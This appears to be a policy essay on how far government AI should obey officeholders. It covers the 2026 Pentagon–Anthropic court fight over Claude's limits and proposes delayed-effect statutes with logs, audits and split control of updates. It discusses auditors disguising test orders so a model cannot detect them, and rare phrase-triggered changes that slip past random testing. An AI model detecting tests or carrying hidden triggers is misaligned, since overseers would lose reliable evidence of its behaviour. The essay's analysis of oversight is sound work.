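Checks based on records of real work are harder for the AI to game. After an election, an auditor could compare how often the AI refused the old government and the new one. The comparison would be rough, because the two governments will have given different orders. A better check is to take orders that the AI carried out for the old government, change the officeholder's name and party, and run them again on a copy of the system that cannot affect anything outside it. The auditor would also have to update the dates and the surrounding files, or the model might detect from the mismatch that the orders were a test.

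## A test on a real case: the 2026 dispute over military use of Claude

Invented orders can show whether an AI treats two parties alike, but not what a government does when its supplier refuses a demand. A real case arose in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over which uses of Claude a contract could rule out. Each has since won in court.

### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,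 in which weapons can kill without a person deciding to.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

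The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. But Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

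On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

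The formal designations followed in March, in two letters, each under a different law. One law, from 2010, covers national security systems. The other, from 2018, covers the whole federal procurement system, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination that Anthropic was a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

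### Two courts, two laws

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. Michael had written the four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

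A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

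The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

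On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, so the two courts did not directly contradict each other about what each law covers, but they took very different views of the government's motives.

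Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the 2018 law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest the law was meant for different threats.

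Lin and Henderson applied the distinction between refusal and active resistance to a company. Anthropic refused openly, which left the Pentagon free to argue, negotiate or leave. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would go on to resist in secret. If the law treats open refusal and secret resistance as the same risk, a supplier that objects to an order has less reason to say so openly. Katsas would answer that an operation fails just as badly when the model stops working for an honourable reason. That is true if the model stops without warning, but much less true if the buyer could read the restriction in the contract beforehand.

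Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot rely on the 2010 designation, and Lin has also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Appeals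 in the two cases could take years.

### Three kinds of control

The dispute mixed up three things that affect obedience in different ways.

| Kind of control | Does it make the AI refuse? | Who can change it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in a contract | No | Both sides, by agreement | An officeholder breaks it in secret |
| Refusal trained into the model | Yes | The company, by retraining or supplying another model | The AI refuses a legitimate order |
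| Power to change later versions | Only if the company uses it that way | The company, though the customer can test or reject a version | A new version obeys or refuses too much, and nobody notices |

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an official had secretly ordered mass surveillance, the contract would not have made Claude refuse.

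So a contract restrains an honest officeholder more than a dishonest one. A legitimate reformer's lawyers will tell their client to comply with the terms, while a would-be autocrat may ignore the contract. The terms still have some value against an autocrat, because an official who wants to object can point to a written promise, and the company can go to court if news of the breach leaks.

Trained refusals don't depend on a leak, but they can also stop good work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A question about a dangerous virus, for example, is routine in a disease agency but may look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to provide suitable access, and Lin found no sign that anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously. The appeals court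 gave such failures more weight. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The government's argument about later changes to Claude shifted during the case. In March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But a model on the Pentagon's classified systems is static, and Anthropic cannot access it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions. The majority accepted this narrower argument, reasoning that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

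The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they use it. Testing should catch crude changes, such as one that makes the model refuse every request about drones, but might miss changes that rarely take effect. If a hidden change affected one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts would have only about a 10% chance of including an affected prompt (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 prompts. If the change responded only to a particular phrase, even 30,000 random prompts might never trigger it.

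This is a reasonable worry about any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. It relied instead on a difference in trust. But someone behind the veil would worry as much about a supplier that admires the president, which could remove a refusal before an election, as about one that dislikes the president, which could add one. Better testing would help against both, while excluding one company for its public criticism does nothing about a supplier that admires the president.

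Agreeing to the Pentagon's contract term would not have dealt with this risk either. Government lawyers wrote that, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, Anthropic might secretly alter a later version of Claude. An "all lawful uses" clause also doesn't change a model's training, so Claude could have kept refusing some lawful requests after Anthropic signed.

### A clause against refusal

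The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, dealt with trained refusals more directly in its draft contract clauses. Under the March 2026 draft, an AI system "must not refuse" on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies. The agency pulled back from that requirement in the June draft.

The trouble at the disease agency makes the March wording appealing. A government that buys software to study infections should not have to find out during an epidemic that the supplier considers the subject too sensitive. The wording would also stop a company from imposing its politics on an agency through the model.

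But much depends on which refusals count as "discretionary". If the term covers every refusal the law does not require, an AI could still decline an illegal order, but it would have to help a ruling party postpone an election if the constitution did not forbid it. That would partly rule out having an AI refuse only requests to help someone entrench power.

A clause like this could also affect how the AI handles doubtful orders. If a supplier breaches its contract whenever the model wrongly refuses, but faces no penalty when the model wrongly obeys, it will train the model to refuse only when an order is almost certainly illegal, even if nobody in government asked for that. A more even-handed clause would penalise both errors and require the supplier to list what its model will refuse before the sale, so that the agency could test those refusals.

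### "Any lawful use" under a president you fear

Supporters of "any lawful use" have a good democratic argument. Congress decides what the military may do, voters choose the president, and a company that wants stricter rules can lobby for them like anyone else. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company should not have a "private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

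Behind the veil, the supporters would have to accept the same clause under a president they feared. For example, one president might order an AI to search shopping and location records for people who probably own guns. Another might order it to search the same records for people who have probably travelled to another state for an abortion. In each case, the president's lawyers conclude that the government doesn't need a warrant because it bought the data legally. Someone who would accept only one of these orders is relying on knowing who gives it.

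The clause's weak point is that the president's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful. A court might disagree, but the people on the list may never learn that the list exists, and on a classified system the supplier won't either. The clause nominally permits only lawful uses, but for a model without trained refusals it would work much like a rule to obey everything.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that much mass surveillance may already be legal. It has been rare partly because there weren't enough people to watch all the cameras or read all the messages, and AI removes that obstacle. This is the strongest reason not to rely on existing law alone. Legislators could count on a shortage of staff to prevent some abuses, so their failure to ban those abuses is not good evidence that they wanted to permit them.

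The right limit on autonomous weapons may depend on where they are used. A chooser who remembered how the South Korean commanders stalled would want a person involved in any decision to use force at home. But in a war against an army whose drones react in seconds, requiring a person's involvement could lose the battle. The chooser might therefore prefer a narrower limit than Anthropic's, one that bans autonomous weapons inside the country but lets the military use tested ones against foreign forces. Amodei's objection that Claude was not yet reliable enough would still apply abroad for as long as it remained true.

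A supporter of the clause could accept all this and still reply that Congress should close the gaps. That is a fair answer if Congress acts before a would-be autocrat takes office, and whether it can do so depends on how a binding rule could pass. Until then, people have to trust the lawyers of every future president under "any lawful use".

### Limits from a company you distrust

Supporters of Anthropic's limits have to imagine a different company setting the limits. A company run by religious conservatives might forbid military hospitals to use its model to arrange abortions, and one run by progressives might forbid the use of its model to deport anyone. Each could call its limit a matter of conscience, as Anthropic did when it told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

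The technology analyst Ben Thompson made perhaps the most forceful argument for government control. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Anthropic's leaders expect, whoever controls it will have power comparable to a government's, and no government can let a private company hold that power on its own terms. He also argued that voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president.

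Thompson's argument gets stronger as AI improves, but so does the case against giving a president unlimited use of it. If AI is as powerful as he supposes, it is dangerous whether a company or a president controls it. His argument supports taking the final decision away from companies, but it doesn't show that the executive alone should have it, because legislatures and courts are also accountable in ways that companies are not.

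Rob Wiblin's point that rulers depend on other people suggests a defence of company limits. If software replaces those people, its suppliers may be among the few left who can refuse. A supplier that declines to build a surveillance system is acting like an official who declines to run one. The comparison is imperfect because one chief executive may decide for every office that uses the model, and that executive could be wrong or a friend of the president.

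Company limits require different kinds of trust. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, which someone who dislikes Anthropic's politics can check. If independent testers find that Claude often mistakes farmers for soldiers, the limit is justified no matter who proposed it. If a later version passes the test, the reason for the limit disappears. The limit on surveillance depends more on a judgment about how much power a government should have over its citizens. Testing the model can't settle that question, so a company has a weaker claim to decide it for the country.

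A limit is also easier to accept if the company fixes it in advance. If Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call during an operation, as Michael recalled, it would have been deciding case by case, knowing who was president and what the president wanted. A company could grant exceptions to a leader it liked and deny them to one it didn't. A published limit that applies to every president makes such favoritism harder, and a general can plan around it.

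A supplier's limit amounts to a veto only if the government cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help with the move. On those facts, a wrongful refusal by Anthropic would delay the Pentagon and perhaps leave it with a worse model, but would not stop it from acting. Either effect could still be serious. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, which is a long time in a war. And if every leading company adopted the same limit, the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing supplier. Patel and Thompson might agree on that point, since a limit that no supplier will break would bind the government much as a law would, without anyone having voted for it.

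### The power to punish a refusal

Patel accepted that the government could decline to buy a product whose terms it disliked. He objected to its attempt to ruin a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. This distinction is useful behind the veil. A government that takes its business elsewhere still has to find another willing supplier. That may not take long if it can also cut companies off from their other customers, because few suppliers will then risk refusing.

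The threat to a company's other business would have the most effect under the president whom company limits are meant to restrain. Suppose a company earns $200 million from a military contract and $5 billion from businesses that also work for the military. It might refuse an order if it would lose only the contract, but if it could lose all $5.2 billion, shareholders will press it to obey. These figures are invented, but Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth's order to contractors would have created this larger risk, and the government no longer defends the order.

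The Pentagon still needs some way to quickly exclude a dangerous supplier, such as one that plants a hidden fault in its model or comes under a foreign government's control. Claude was also inside other contractors' products, so ending one contract would not have removed it. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that cutting Claude off entirely was better than a slow inquiry into every use. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably have dealt with subcontractors, and found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered them.

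Someone who did not know which president would hold this power, or which company would face it, would probably let the government stop buying from a supplier for almost any lawful reason. They would require much more before the government could call the supplier a security threat, including evidence of something covert and a chance to reply before the label took effect, unless there was a real emergency. Those conditions would protect a conservative company under a Democratic president as well as Anthropic under Trump, but they would not have saved Anthropic's contract, because the Pentagon could still have decided it wanted a model without the two limits.

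## Step seven: make the rule bind before its authors know whom it will bind

Everyone who took a side in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic knew which president and which company were involved. Legislators who write an obedience rule will also know who is president, but they can write it so that they can't tell whom it will help.

Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls provisions that do this "veil rules." A blind trust is an everyday example. If an official who regulates the stock market puts her shares in one, she can't tell which of her decisions would make her richer, though she still knows who she is, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil.

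### How a constitution hides who will gain

The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws and bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a court hearing, so criminal laws must mostly be general and apply only to future acts. Without these bans, legislators who wanted to punish an enemy could pass a law against past thefts after checking that their friends had never stolen anything, or they could threaten that enemy alone with death for any future theft. Because of the bans, anyone who writes a harsh law runs some risk of facing it.

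Making decisions last can have a similar effect. A judge who protects a left-wing protester today may have to protect a right-wing one later. But Vermeule doubts that this restrains people much, because they often care far more about the present. They can also write a decision so narrowly that it settles only one case, as the Supreme Court did in *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election. And their successors can reinterpret the decision, so anyone who expects that will think that if they restrain themselves now, others won't do the same later.

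Delay addresses the first of these weaknesses by keeping the decision from taking effect in the present. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which James Madison proposed in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992, stops a change in Congress's pay from taking effect until after the next House election. Even without the amendment, voters could punish greedy members, because Congress has to publish what it spends. The amendment adds doubt about who will get the money, since a member with an even chance of losing the next election may be voting a pay rise for a rival.

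The doubt is much smaller for a member with a safe seat. It is also smaller for senators, because they serve six years and the amendment delays a pay change only until the next House election. A senator who votes for a raise in the first year of a term can still collect it for about four years. Vermeule thinks this was probably a compromise, since waiting for every senator to face the voters would have delayed pay changes for years.

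A lottery would be the most direct way to keep the people writing a rule from knowing who will benefit from it. Courts already use lotteries to select jury pools and panels of judges, but the Constitution hardly uses them.

### Lost information and lost energy

Veil rules have drawbacks. If every law took effect ten years after Congress passed it, members would have little idea whom it would help, but the country would always live under laws written by people who knew nothing of the past decade.

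The other drawback is a loss of what the Constitution's framers called "energy". They thought self-interest drove politicians to act, and that impartial reason was a much weaker motive. Politicians who don't know who will gain from a decision may not bother to make it.

Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution has more veil rules for Congress than for presidents. Congress can't pass a criminal law against something a person has already done, but a president can pardon a friend, and prosecutors can decide whom to charge after they know who broke the law. Energy explains this difference better than the loss of information does, because with suitable assumptions the loss of information could explain any pattern. The framers feared that legislatures would do too much and presidents too little, so they accepted some self-serving decisions in return for an active president.

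Vermeule offers this as a reading of the Constitution, not as advice. He notes that, after a century of presidential government, someone might prefer more veil rules for the executive. AI strengthens that case because a president with an AI workforce will have ample means to act. AI doesn't supply the motive to act, but a rule that stopped only attempts to escape removal would leave presidents their honest motives, such as winning re-election by governing well.

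### Four provisions for government AI

Vermeule was not writing about AI. Applied to it, his devices suggest a statute with four provisions:

- The same rule applies to every officeholder.
- It takes effect only after the next presidential election.
- Only another statute can change it.
- Congress reviews it on a date fixed in advance.

A legislature could get round the first provision by adding an exception. If the AI must refuse mass tracking except to enforce immigration law, it will be more useful to a president who promised deportations than to one who promised gun control. Before voting, legislators could apply the draft to real orders from recent presidents of both parties and count how many it would have stopped. The drafters would have to explain an uneven count, though it wouldn't prove bias, because one president may have given more abusive orders.

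Delaying the start can change what a selfish party wants. Suppose a party gains 10 from an obedient AI while in office and loses 15 while its opponents are. The party is in office now and has an even chance of winning the next election. If a rule makes the AI less obedient starting next term, the party expects to give up a gain of 5 (half of 10) and avoid a loss of 7.5 (half of 15).

| When the rule applies | Effect this term | Expected effect next term | Total |
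|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | −10 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Next term only | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The party will oppose a rule that starts now and support one that starts after the election. Even if it cares only half as much about the next term as about this one, the delayed rule is worth 1.25 to it. But a party that puts its chance of winning above 60% will oppose the delayed rule too, because it would expect to lose more from the rule than it saved. These figures are illustrative.

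If Congress passed the rule in mid-2027 but delayed its effect until January 2029, the president could sign ten-year contracts for obedient systems in the meantime. The statute should therefore cover systems already in use when it takes effect. It could require agencies to keep records immediately, because keeping records doesn't prevent a president from carrying out a lawful programme. Nobody in 2027 knows what AI will be able to do in 2029, so Congress would do better to list the orders an AI must refuse than to specify how engineers should test it.

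If only a statute could change the rule, the president could not change it alone. Forethought points out that a Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. But a president's lawyers could still reinterpret a statute. They would have less room to do so if the statute banned specific acts, such as helping to postpone a federal election, than if it banned "undemocratic" orders.

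The review date lets Congress correct mistakes, but the rule shouldn't expire on that date. If Congress had to renew it, a president could probably end it by vetoing the renewal, and either house could end it by doing nothing. The rule should stay in force until Congress replaces it, and any replacement should also take effect only after the next presidential election.

The best time for a review is early in a presidential term. Vermeule quotes Senator John Sherman, who told colleagues in 1886 that a bill on counting electoral votes had reached them "at the beginning of an administration", when neither party could gain from it. A year before an election, the parties have a much better idea of who will win.

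### If the law stays and the model changes

The easiest way to evade such a statute is to change the AI. An agency could retrain the model, buy a different one or rewrite its standing instructions. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to the task rather than to a particular product. Any system that helps make arrests or run elections would have to pass the same tests, and pass them again after every change.

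Somebody also has to notice the change. Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and that the law treat these logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. The logs could include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files and instructions that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could then see which version handled each order. Forethought also wants the system to report suspicious activity automatically to a court or a congressional committee, and it wants the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to have more capacity to audit national security AI.

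Logs and audits reveal a change only after someone has made it, but splitting control over updates could prevent it. Suppose a new version can run only if two of three parties approve it: the agency, the supplier and an inspector who answers to Congress. A president who controls the agency and can threaten the supplier already has two approvals, so one of the two approvals has to be the inspector's.

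But then the inspector could delay an urgent repair. One answer is to let the agency return to the last approved version at any time without asking anyone. It could undo a faulty update within minutes, but it couldn't use the repair to remove a refusal.

| Way round the rule | Logs | Outside audit | Split control of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace the model | Show when the version changed | Can find missing refusals by repeating old tests | Prevents the new version from running |
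| Rewrite the standing instructions | Keep the old and new wording | Can compare their effects | Prevents the change, if the rule covers instructions |
| Describe a grave order as routine | Keep the order and what the AI did | Can connect orders given to different agents | Does nothing |
| Give the work to loyal officials | Show little, beyond a sudden drop in AI use | Can investigate the drop | Does nothing |

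The statute doesn't have to prevent the last route, because a president who takes it will again depend on people who may refuse.

### What Congress is considering

The military AI proposals in Congress deal mostly with how the armed forces buy, test and supervise AI, and much less with the orders AI should refuse. The main one is part of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual act that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June 2026.

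According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee wants commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

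The draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in several Democratic senators' bills. This matters because a president's lawyers would look for gaps in these protections.

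The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop it with a memo. This is one of the draft's duller provisions, but it may be among the most useful for someone behind the veil. The committee largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would add its rules to the United States Code, where they would stay until Congress removed them.

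The draft's main weakness is its reliance on human judgment, which protects nobody if the human is a loyal commander. Another is that it assigns testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds, and an officeholder who cuts the testers' funding can evade a rule without repealing it.

The House's priorities look somewhat different. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after arranging to attach a separate bill on voter eligibility. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill had failed by receiving 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

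In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. On 3 December, lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chips, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). If Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again.

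Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. Companies would then have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

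These reports could expose a supplier that secretly changes a model, which was one of the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic. They would do much less about an officeholder who orders the change, because the companies would report to the Pentagon. Sending the same reports to a congressional committee would help with both. The Senate's defence bill already has a section whose title closely matches that of the Banks–Gillibrand bill, according to the copy in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The idea could therefore become law through the defence bill even if the separate bill fails.

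A 2027 bill for the intelligence agencies has also left committee. The Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* reports that the bill includes measures by Senator Mark Kelly to make the agencies' use of AI more transparent.

### A Congress and a president from different parties

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. Forethought expects divided government to increase oversight, because the majority in Congress has a reason to investigate the other party's president. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congress had begun to push back before the election, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' defence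 bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

Passing a law is harder than holding a hearing because Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In practice, an obedience rule would need support from both parties, which brings it closer to the broad agreement that Buchanan and Tullock wanted for lasting rules. The defence bill is the most promising place for one because Congress passes it every year. The Congressional Research Service lists six years since the late 1970s in which a defence authorisation act became law despite a presidential veto.

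If a Democratic majority wrote a rule that restrained Trump at once, he would have every reason to veto it, and his supporters would have good reason to call it partisan. A rule that started in January 2029 would never restrain him, because the Constitution bars him from being elected again, so he would have less personal reason to object. Republicans and Democrats in Congress would both have to decide without knowing whether the next president will come from their party.

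Democrats would have to accept two more years without the rule to get that agreement. If they believe that Trump himself is the danger, they may not think it is worth the wait. They could still try to pass limits on particular abuses immediately and let the general rule start later. The agreement will probably be easier to reach in 2027 than in 2028, when polls and nominations will have given both parties a better idea of who will win.

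### The president's power to carry out the law

A president could object that the Constitution makes the president responsible for executing the law, and that executing it requires interpreting it. If Congress orders the government's AI to refuse certain instructions, the software could block the president from carrying out that responsibility. The objection will get stronger as AI replaces the officials who could do the work instead. Vermeule's history also supports it, since the framers deliberately gave presidents room to act with energy.

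But Congress has long regulated how the executive works. Vermeule's example is the Administrative Procedure Act, which stops agencies from treating similar cases differently without good reason. Courts also stop agencies from making rules retroactively unless Congress has clearly allowed it. In his view, such laws already do much of what veil rules would do for the executive. An obedience rule could be seen as another such law, setting standards for the government's equipment.

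That reply is strongest when Congress limits a power that it gave the president, such as the power to audit taxpayers. It is weaker for powers that come directly from the Constitution, such as the power to grant pardons or command troops in battle. Congress can go too far, and the Supreme Court eventually rejected laws like the Tenure of Office Act, which Andrew Johnson defied. A careful statute would therefore leave pardons alone and focus on orders that no president has the authority to give, such as an order to keep Congress from meeting.

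It could also leave most legal interpretation to the president's lawyers and have the AI wait for a judge only when an order would weaken a court, an election or the legislature. The Supreme Court might not uphold even this narrow rule. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that some judges will give the executive a good deal of freedom when it says national security is at stake.

### Binding people who never voted for it

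The other objection is democratic. Voters in 2035 may want something different from what Congress chose in 2027, when some of them were children. Vermeule gives a practical reason to take this seriously: later decision-makers usually know more about how a rule is working.

An ordinary statute doesn't bind very tightly, because a later Congress can repeal it, including the provision that delays changes until after the next election. A party that won the presidency and both houses might remove the whole rule within weeks. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent that. The statute mainly stops an officeholder from changing the AI alone and in secret. Someone who wanted an AI to help postpone elections would have to ask Congress to allow it in a public vote.

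Still, the rule could frustrate a majority. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 senators could keep an outdated rule in force against the other 59. A reformer whose programme depended on changing it might wait years. That is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden orders short, and to let a simple majority in each house change the rule at the fixed review.

Having no rule binds later voters too, because governments may be unable to undo the automation they inherit, as in Peterson's model. If today's officeholders buy an AI that obeys every order and let the officials it replaces leave, voters in 2035 will have to live with that choice.
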